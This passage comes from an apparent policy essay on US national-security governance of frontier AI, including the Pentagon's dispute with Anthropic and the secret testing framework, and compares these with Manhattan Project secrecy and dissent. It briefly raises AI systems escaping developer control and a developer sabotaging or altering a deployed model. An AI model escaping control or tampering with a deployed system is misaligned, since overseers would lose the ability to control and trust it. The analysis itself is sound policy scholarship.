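| Procedure, deadlines and appeals | Little, beyond details that officials could remove | Know whether the review is fair or optional |
| Legal authority | Confidentiality of legal advice, but not of the authority itself | Challenge the programme in court |

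Trump has already published part of the procedure in his order, which gives the length of the review and names the official who decides which models are covered. Nobody appears to have argued that publishing those details was dangerous. Some passages of the framework may reveal more, such as the ability that triggers a review, but officials could black those out and release the rest. They claim that nothing in the seven-page framework can safely be released, which is hard to believe of rules for a voluntary programme.

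Keeping the tests secret, even for good reasons, leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), points out that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work, assess the tests. The questions would stay secret, but the NSA would no longer be the only body checking them.

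### A security measure without a claim of survival

The framework does not fit the standard account of securitization, because no official appears to have justified it by saying that the nation might not survive. Officials did use the language of security to defend the secrecy, but the order's language about national security is mild, and the October letter's warning of grave damage, though serious, is familiar from disputes over government records.

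The companies' acceptance is also hard to interpret. They could refuse in theory, and at least one, OpenAI, took part and spoke well of the process. But OpenAI had earlier delayed a general release at the government's request, two weeks after the government forced a competitor to withdraw its models. Companies in that position may cooperate more out of fear of the government than because they agree there is a threat. Congress did not vote on the framework, and several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it.

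Whether officials set aside a binding rule depends largely on whether the review is voluntary. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies without waiting for a request, and limits their power to enforce unpublished ones against people who had no notice of them. A truly voluntary arrangement with a few companies may fall outside that duty. If Conner is right that companies need approval in practice, the administration may be running a licensing system under rules that it should have published. The exemptions it has claimed are part of ordinary law, and a court can still reject them, so the refusal to disclose does not by itself show that the administration took an exceptional measure.

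How much the national security framing contributed to the secrecy is the most uncertain part. Mythos presented officials with a real danger, and some secrecy about hacking tests would have made sense under any framing. The 2024 agreements had already left testing largely confidential under a president who talked about safety and regulation. Large companies gain from private rules that smaller competitors cannot read. Trump, who had promised not to burden the industry, may also have preferred not to publish what looks like regulation. Any of these could explain why the framework is secret, even if no one believed the country's survival was at stake.

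Security language probably helped officials extend secrecy from the tests to the rules. The order classified only the tests, but by October the government was claiming the same national security exemption for the framework and for its messages about trusted partners. An agency that wanted to hide these records for commercial or political reasons would find the exemption useful, because judges defer to agencies more readily on it than on most others. If a judge rejects the claim and officials keep withholding the rules on other grounds, that will suggest national security was not their main reason.

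## Emergency powers and decisions made without new law

Besides withholding documents, American presidents can use stronger national security powers to put government orders ahead of everyone else's, exclude a supplier from defence work, forbid a company to serve foreigners and speed up environmental reviews. Most of these powers were in law before the current arguments about AI, so officials can apply them within days.

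### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. The act also lets the president make companies prioritise orders he considers necessary for national defence over their other work. Most of these orders carry a "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of civilian orders. The defence secretary or his deputy can give the most urgent programmes a "DX" rating, which outranks DO. In 2007 the Pentagon gave a DX rating to mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq so that their makers could get scarce parts first.

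In 2024, the USCC recommended a DX rating for AI. The rating gives orders priority but provides no money, although MeriTalk describes it as a source of top funding. A chip maker with a DX order for the AGI programme would have to fill it before an order from Google or a lower-rated order for a missile. The rating would not exempt an AI system from any safety test.

Under the Defense Production Act, a company generally has to accept a rated order for something it normally sells, and wilfully refusing one is a crime. But the rules let it reject an order if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that limits on the use of its model are terms of this kind. The act clearly lets the government move ahead of other buyers, but it is much less clear that officials could use it to demand a model without the developer's restrictions. A company can take that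 question to court. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically.

### Exclusion, export controls and faster permits

Two laws let the defence secretary exclude a supplier whose products might endanger military systems. Congress passed the first, known as Section 3252, because it feared that a global electronics industry left the military open to attack. To use it, the secretary must find a risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. He must also find that no less intrusive remedy is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. A company can challenge the decision in a federal district court.

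The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In urgent cases the secretary can act before the company has a chance to respond. The company then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

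Export controls leave less room for judicial review. The Commerce Department can require a licence for technology that it thinks could harm national security or foreign policy, and it can impose the requirement by sending a letter to a single company. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but not simply that their decision was unreasonable.

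Several laws allow environmental exemptions. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and that July he signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. He told agencies to identify projects that could skip detailed environmental review and to offer federal land for building. The agency that owns the land or issues the permit usually decides whether a project is exempt. Opponents can sue, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on such reviews. Many private data centres need no federal environmental review because they use no federal land or money.

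### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the government's history with Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies began using the company's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

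That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

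On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and said he would otherwise either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off access that day. Hegseth signed formal designations under both Section 3252 and FASCSA on 3 March.

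The government's main justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the summer the government had dropped that argument, since no one disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

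Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, and that a supplier who argues openly about contract terms is not an adversary. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one from Michael. Hegseth's letters to Congress omitted the discussion of less intrusive measures that the law requires. The government conceded that no statute allowed the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products.

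The D.C. Circuit ruled differently on the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

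According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as "manipulating" it under FASCSA, even without a hostile motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they said the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted the Pentagon's fear that a defence system using Claude might fail to act when needed.

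The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the wording differs, but they disagree about Hegseth's motive. The appeals court found that he excluded Anthropic because it rejected a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had not punished the company during years of advocacy on AI safety. Lin found that he had retaliated for public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum supports her finding, because it cites the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as raising the risk. Anthropic's refusal clearly started the conflict, but the memorandum is strong evidence that publicity also played a part.

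Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the claim that Anthropic was dangerous. This point is weaker, because a military that depends on a supplier it distrusts might reasonably want to compel or replace it. Michael's email to Amodei the day after the formal designation is stronger evidence against the claim. He wrote that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he thought Anthropic might sabotage American forces.

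The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

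### Was the Anthropic case about safety or procurement?

The Pentagon did not need emergency powers to stop buying Claude. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Lin did not require him to keep this one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Elected leaders also have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how the country fights. On this view, the case was an ordinary contract dispute, although the penalty was highly unusual.

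The disagreement was partly about safety, because Anthropic doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when they met. In court, the government argued mainly about trust and control and did not try to show that Claude was ready for this use, so the exclusion punished a safety objection that the government had not answered.

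The appeals court's ruling could affect other developers too. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a common safety method, and the majority's reasoning would let the Pentagon treat such training as a supply chain risk whenever officials dislike a refusal. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to this in her dissent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of a contractor that must agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat".

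This is also the clearest case so far of officials setting aside binding rules, at least in the measures that Lin struck down. Trump said that the company was endangering American lives, troops and national security, and he and Hegseth both accused it of trying to dictate to the military. They did not justify the measures by citing a race with China or the survival of the nation. The case shows that officials can break rules in the name of security without a full securitizing move.

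### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the national security concern.

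A US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Officials had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic saw no other way to be sure of complying. Fable 5 stayed offline for about 18 days.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The order's legal basis was open to argument, because Commerce officials had treated remote use of a provider's computers as a service, not an export, in older guidance on cloud computing. A court might have accepted a different rule for powerful AI, but Anthropic complied without challenging the order in court.

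The suspension probably served safety in some sense, since officials were restricting a model they considered dangerous. A government that learns of a serious danger on a Friday afternoon may not have time for a hearing, but this one could have explained its decision later, at least in outline. Without an explanation, outside experts could not judge whether the danger was real, whether foreigners were the right people to exclude, or whether 18 days was long enough.

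### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws that the House had passed. The order pursued a similar aim without new legislation. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

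Trump justified the order partly by writing that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that companies could not win it under cumbersome regulation. He also complained that 50 different sets of rules would burden start-ups, that some states regulated business beyond their borders, and that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. Only the first reason concerns foreign rivals, and a president who wanted lighter regulation could have signed much the same order for the other reasons alone.

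A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so state laws remained in force unless a judge or Congress acted against them. Trump used no emergency power, and states could challenge the funding conditions in court. The order still matters for safety because Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a successful lawsuit against it could remove those duties without replacing them. Trump did ask his advisers to propose a national standard and to leave state child safety laws alone.

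### Powers proposed, threatened and used

| Power | Status | Main subject | Effect on safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX rating for AI, 2024 | Proposed | Supplies for an AGI programme | None directly |
| Defense Production Act against Anthropic, February 2026 | Threatened | Military use of Claude | Would have overridden the developer's limits |
| Section 3252 designation and ban on contractors' dealings, February and March 2026 | Used; ruled unlawful | Military use of Claude | Punished a refusal made partly on safety grounds |
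| FASCSA exclusion, March 2026 | Used; upheld, rehearing requested | Military use of Claude | Same, and put trained refusals at legal risk |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Used | An undisclosed security concern | Restricted the models without public review |
| Faster data-centre permits, July 2025 | Used | Energy and construction | Shortened environmental review, not AI testing |
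| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Used, but no emergency power | Regulation | Threatened some state safety rules |

One fair objection is that most of these powers are routine. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year under the Defense Production Act, mostly for ordinary military goods. Exporters apply for licences every day, and agencies have long excused minor projects from full environmental review. The legislature also chose to grant these powers, as France's did in its health emergency.

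The objection is strong for the DX rating and the permits, but weaker for the exclusion of Anthropic. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes the 2018 law as rarely used. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic was apparently the first American company to receive such a designation, which officials had more commonly applied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also took some steps that no statute authorized. Officials routinely apply export controls to chips and machine tools, but they were not previously known to have used them to cut off customers' access to a widely available AI model overnight.

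The amount of review also varied more than "routine" suggests. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures on 9 March and won an injunction against some of them 17 days later. Its lawyers could read the memorandum behind the designation and show where it was wrong. The June order affected far more people, but Anthropic received no specific reasons it could challenge in the same way.

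## Dissent and safety review in the American atomic bomb programme

In 2024 the USCC called for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The US Army ran that project under General Leslie Groves from 1942 and built the atomic bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Historians have had decades to read its files, so they know far more about how Groves and his superiors treated doubters than they yet know about the secret rules for testing AI.

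### Who was in on the secret

President Franklin Roosevelt approved the project in March 1942 in a short note asking for "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project. Groves relied mainly on compartmentalization, which meant telling each worker only what the job required. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that people could discuss their work only with designated supervisors and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites. Groves also considered paper a security hazard and put as little as he could in writing.

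J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. He argued that they could not solve hard problems without talking to each other, and won permission for weekly meetings at which senior staff spoke fairly freely. Groves could accept this because building the bomb depended on open technical discussion, but he had no such reason to let people discuss whether to use it.

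The project's leaders also bypassed Congress, the audience in securitization theory's terms, by keeping the project secret from all but a few senior members, whom they briefed in 1944. Wellerstein explains that in one respect they feared Congress more than Germany, because Congress could cut the money or force a public debate, while German knowledge of the project probably couldn't stop it. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to do both unless officials told him what the money was for. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused, and Engel eventually gave way.

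The project kept the bomb secret from most members of Congress until the public learned of it, but was less successful at keeping the secret from others. Newspapers printed stories about atomic weapons during the war, and Soviet spies obtained details of the design. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's official history.

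### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

One safety question did get serious attention inside the project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. *Producing Collapse* (Mian and Pelopidas, 2022) reports that Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility".

Physicists could examine the danger by comparing two rates. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. Let $G(T)$ be the energy that fusion would add each second to air at temperature $T$, and $L(T)$ the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. A fire could keep itself going only if

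$$G(T) > L(T)$$

at some temperature that a bomb could produce. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, judged ignition "incredibly unlikely". Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but they still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

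On the eve of that first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Mian and Pelopidas take this as a sign that some doubt remained but stopped nobody. The bet is weak evidence of doubt, because nobody could have collected winnings if the atmosphere had caught fire. But Mian and Pelopidas are right that a small group accepted the remaining uncertainty on behalf of everyone else.

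The episode shows that people in a secret programme can examine a catastrophic risk competently. The conditions were unusually good because the relevant experts already worked on the project, they could state the question in terms of known physics, and Groves had as much reason as anyone to want the right answer. The answer was also reassuring, and nobody knows what Groves would have done if the calculation had shown roughly even odds of catastrophe, three years into a project that had cost about $2 billion.

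### The Franck Report

Doubts about using the bomb were strongest at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. By 1945 the most urgent work had moved elsewhere, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that the Chicago scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts.

Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb's use and postwar policy. On 1 June the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and two other contractors, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The same day it recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory and advised the committee, told his staff about its findings the next day. Seven of them, led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck, had written a reply by 11 June.

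In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. They thought a nuclear arms race would begin no later than "the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. They estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the report, although its spies had helped.

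The Franck Report urged the government to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then to seek international control of uranium. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. The report also argued that if international control seemed hopeless, the country should delay revealing the bomb, since every month of delay would lengthen the American lead.

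Franck and his colleagues also used security language, writing of a Pearl Harbor magnified a thousandfold in every major American city. But they reached the opposite conclusion to Groves, because they thought the greatest danger would come from an arms race that the United States was about to start.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide to Stimson told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town, so he handed it to an assistant. Compton complained in a cover note that the group had not considered the lives an early victory would save (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

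The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers did consider a demonstration. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported on 16 June that their fellow scientists were divided, and gave both sides' reasons. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social or military problems. The committee had already made its recommendation before they reported.

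### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, had helped to start the programme. In 1939 he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to look into such weapons. In March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Szilard wrote a memorandum asking Roosevelt to weigh the long-term consequences of using the bomb. Roosevelt died before they could meet, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, refused to pass Szilard's arguments on to the new president, Harry Truman.

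Szilard then wrote a petition. The final version, dated 17 July, carried 70 names, including his own. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. This was milder than Szilard's earlier position that the United States should not use the bomb at all.

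At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, 67 people signed the petition before the authorities stopped its circulation. The authorities' reason, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), was that a petition against using the bomb implied that a usable bomb existed. By that reasoning, any argument about the bomb's use was a breach of security. Compartmentalization had already limited who could sign, since most workers did not know what they were making.

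Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure, and that he was ashamed of having agreed. But in July 1945 he wrote to Szilard that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal, and that he felt entitled to campaign only for less secrecy. The letter is probably the better guide to what he thought at the time.

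Compton had the Chicago staff polled that month. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Whatever military use would be most effective | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender | 46% |
| A demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 26% |
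| A public demonstration, but no military use | 11% |
| Secrecy and no use in this war | 2% |

The most popular option was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration" could have meant an explosion over open country or an attack on a base. Even so, 85% of voters chose an option other than the most effective immediate attack. The extracts that explained the options were marked secret, and Daniels had every copy returned and destroyed.

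Szilard had to send *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) through the chain of command, from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Officials did not declassify one surviving copy until July 1957, although it contains nothing about how to build a bomb.

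Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July 1945 he wrote to ask Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, what Szilard had discussed with him two years earlier (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945). If Cherwell had said that they talked about secret work, Szilard could have been charged under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard had been discreet "to the point of brusqueness" and had mostly worried about an arms race.

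The other signers had less protection than a famous physicist. Officials later drew up lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, but some objected to such work and would have left anyway.

### Civilian control and "restricted data"

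After Hiroshima the scientists could at last argue in public. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill prepared by the War Department. It would have allowed serving officers to help run atomic energy and set long prison terms for breaches of security. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the bill, but many younger scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge went to Washington to oppose it. The campaign also drew in people outside physics. George Pepper (1945), the secretary of a Hollywood committee of artists and scientists, sent an analysis of the bill to the chemist Linus Pauling and planned to recruit others at the University of California.

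Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. In January 1946, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked the Manhattan Project to declassify the report to support the bill. The censors agreed but demanded changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that some changes had a plausible technical purpose, such as cutting references to thorium to hide American interest in it. Other deleted sentences were purely political, including a warning that a surprise attack could destroy the chances of international agreement. The censors also inked out a fear that other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

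The government had published its own technical history of the bomb, the Smyth Report, within days of Hiroshima. It told the public a good deal about how the bomb worked while censoring an argument about whether to drop it. Wellerstein thinks the motive was mostly political, because Congress was then deciding who should control atomic energy.

The May-Johnson bill failed, and Truman signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act put the bomb programme under an Atomic Energy Commission of five Senate-confirmed civilians and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. Open debate had changed who was in charge, but the act also made much of the wartime secrecy permanent. It defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their materials, or using those materials for power, unless the commission decided to release it. Senators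 working on the bill tightened this part after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

Lawyers later described such information as "born secret", because the definition covered even what a private citizen worked out independently. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts the case of Howard Morland, a journalist with no clearance who pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1979, more than thirty years after the exceptional wartime measure became ordinary law, the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing his article. It eventually dropped the case.

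### Secret advice against the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 act also gave the commission a General Advisory Committee of scientists, which Oppenheimer chaired. After the Soviet test in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The eight members who met at the end of October thought a determined effort would probably succeed within five years, but all advised against it. Six warned that the bomb might become a "weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

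This time the dissent reached the president. The commissioners, who were themselves divided, sent the advice to Truman, and he appointed three senior officials to consider the matter. On 31 January 1950 he met them for a few minutes, established that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and announced that American work on one would continue. Oppenheimer's committee had a legal right to be consulted, which probably explains much of why its dissent got further than Szilard's, which had to go through the chain of command.

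The public heard little of the case against the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided. A senator had let the subject slip on television in November 1949, but the General Advisory Committee's report stayed secret for many years. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped *Scientific American* from printing part of an article by Bethe on the bomb and had 3,000 copies burned.

Truman's fear was reasonable. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and they tested a true one in 1955, three years after the Americans. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. A public debate might well have ended in the same decision.

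### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer later lost his position partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance and sent him a list of charges written by Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past ties to communists, which officials had largely known about when they cleared him, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943. Another charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

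A three-member board held closed hearings in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer used classified documents that Oppenheimer's own lawyers could not see. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The commissioners agreed, four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired. They cited his character and associations and denied that they were punishing him for his opinions.

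The false story was a legitimate security concern, so disagreement over the bomb was not the only possible reason for revoking the clearance. But if officials had cared only about protecting secrets, they could have let the clearance lapse. Other government scientists could see that unwelcome advice might later count against them, even if they had been asked for it and gave it in secret.

In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, had been a security risk.

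### Separating the regulator from the promoter

The commission's duties also conflicted. It built weapons, and a 1954 law made it responsible for both promoting nuclear power and licensing reactors. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they had doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown, and critics accused managers of playing down those doubts.

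In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave reactor safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The new regulator had no authority over the weapons programme. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the weapons plants until 1988, and that board can only make recommendations. Independent review came first to commercial nuclear power, where companies needed licences and critics could attend hearings.

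Trump's Super Intelligence Force is similarly supposed to both keep the United States in the lead and protect the public. The conflict between these tasks is milder because the force does not license anything, but the officials who judge whether a model is dangerous also answer to a president who wants the United States to stay ahead.

### How far the comparison holds

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, and that people disagree about its risks much more than about a bomb's. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks nuclear history can still provide warnings.

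The war is probably the most important difference between the bomb programme and AI. Congress had declared it, so nobody needed persuading that the country was in danger, and many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. The project continued after Germany's defeat, but when the war ended, Congress took up the control of atomic energy. A race with China has no obvious end that would bring AI back to ordinary politics.

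The Manhattan Project also belonged to the state and had one product. Groves controlled where his scientists went and whom they talked to, and a single attack would reveal the weapon. AI companies sell their models to millions of people, so outsiders can test them, as the GAO's investigators did. Employees can resign and speak publicly, as far as their contracts and the law allow. Companies also train and release new models all the time, so the decision whether to proceed comes up repeatedly.

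These differences make the Manhattan Project a poor description of AI today. They are a weaker defence of proposals to copy the project, because a merged national programme with cleared staff on guarded sites would remove most of the differences. The congressional oversight that Aschenbrenner wanted would improve on the arrangements of 1945 and resembles what the 1946 act established. But the advisers of 1949 worked under that act, and the public still could not read their advice.

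The ignition calculation is also a doubtful precedent for AI safety. The physicists had an equation and a good idea of which quantities to put into it. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a system will escape its developers' control. Many of the people best able to find mistakes work at rival companies, universities or foreign institutes, and a closed programme would lose some of them.

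Aschenbrenner hopes that secrecy would preserve a long American lead in AI, which the country could use for safety work. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave rivals close behind, with little time for such work. The American lead with the atomic bomb lasted four years, which could be long enough for a good deal of safety work, but the United States used much of that time to build more bombs.

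## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Some scientists and politicians said that the atomic bomb endangered all of humanity, which implied that countries should control it together. Others said that an enemy with the bomb would endanger the United States, so the country had to stay ahead. A similar disagreement now divides people who write about AI. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence before China does, while many AI researchers fear that superintelligence could endanger everyone, no matter who builds it.

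### Claims above the level of the state

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea of macrosecuritization in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) to cover security claims on a scale larger than the nation. The Copenhagen School had until then concentrated on what it calls the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. It expected most securitization to happen there, because a nation can easily present a rival as a threat, whereas someone who wants to protect the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

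A security claim can extend beyond one country without concerning all of humanity. During the Cold War, American leaders presented communism as a threat to the free world, and governments came to see many local conflicts as parts of that larger one. Buzan and Wæver call a set of security claims linked in this way a constellation. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the "free world" likewise reaches beyond one country but still divides people into two camps.

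Other claims do concern all of humanity. In *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, Dalaqua (2011) studied campaigners for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. They described an urgent threat to the existence of humankind and offered a way out, as the theory would predict. They gained a hearing on military affairs but did not achieve disarmament. By 2017 they had persuaded most of the world's governments, and 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear-armed countries, which would have to give up their weapons, has joined it.

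### Sears on the great powers

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain failures of this kind. In *Existential security* (2020), he warned that thinking in terms of national security could make threats to humanity worse. He wanted security policy to protect humankind through mutual restraint and resilience. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), he asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers they all share. He died in March 2023, before he could turn the thesis into a book.

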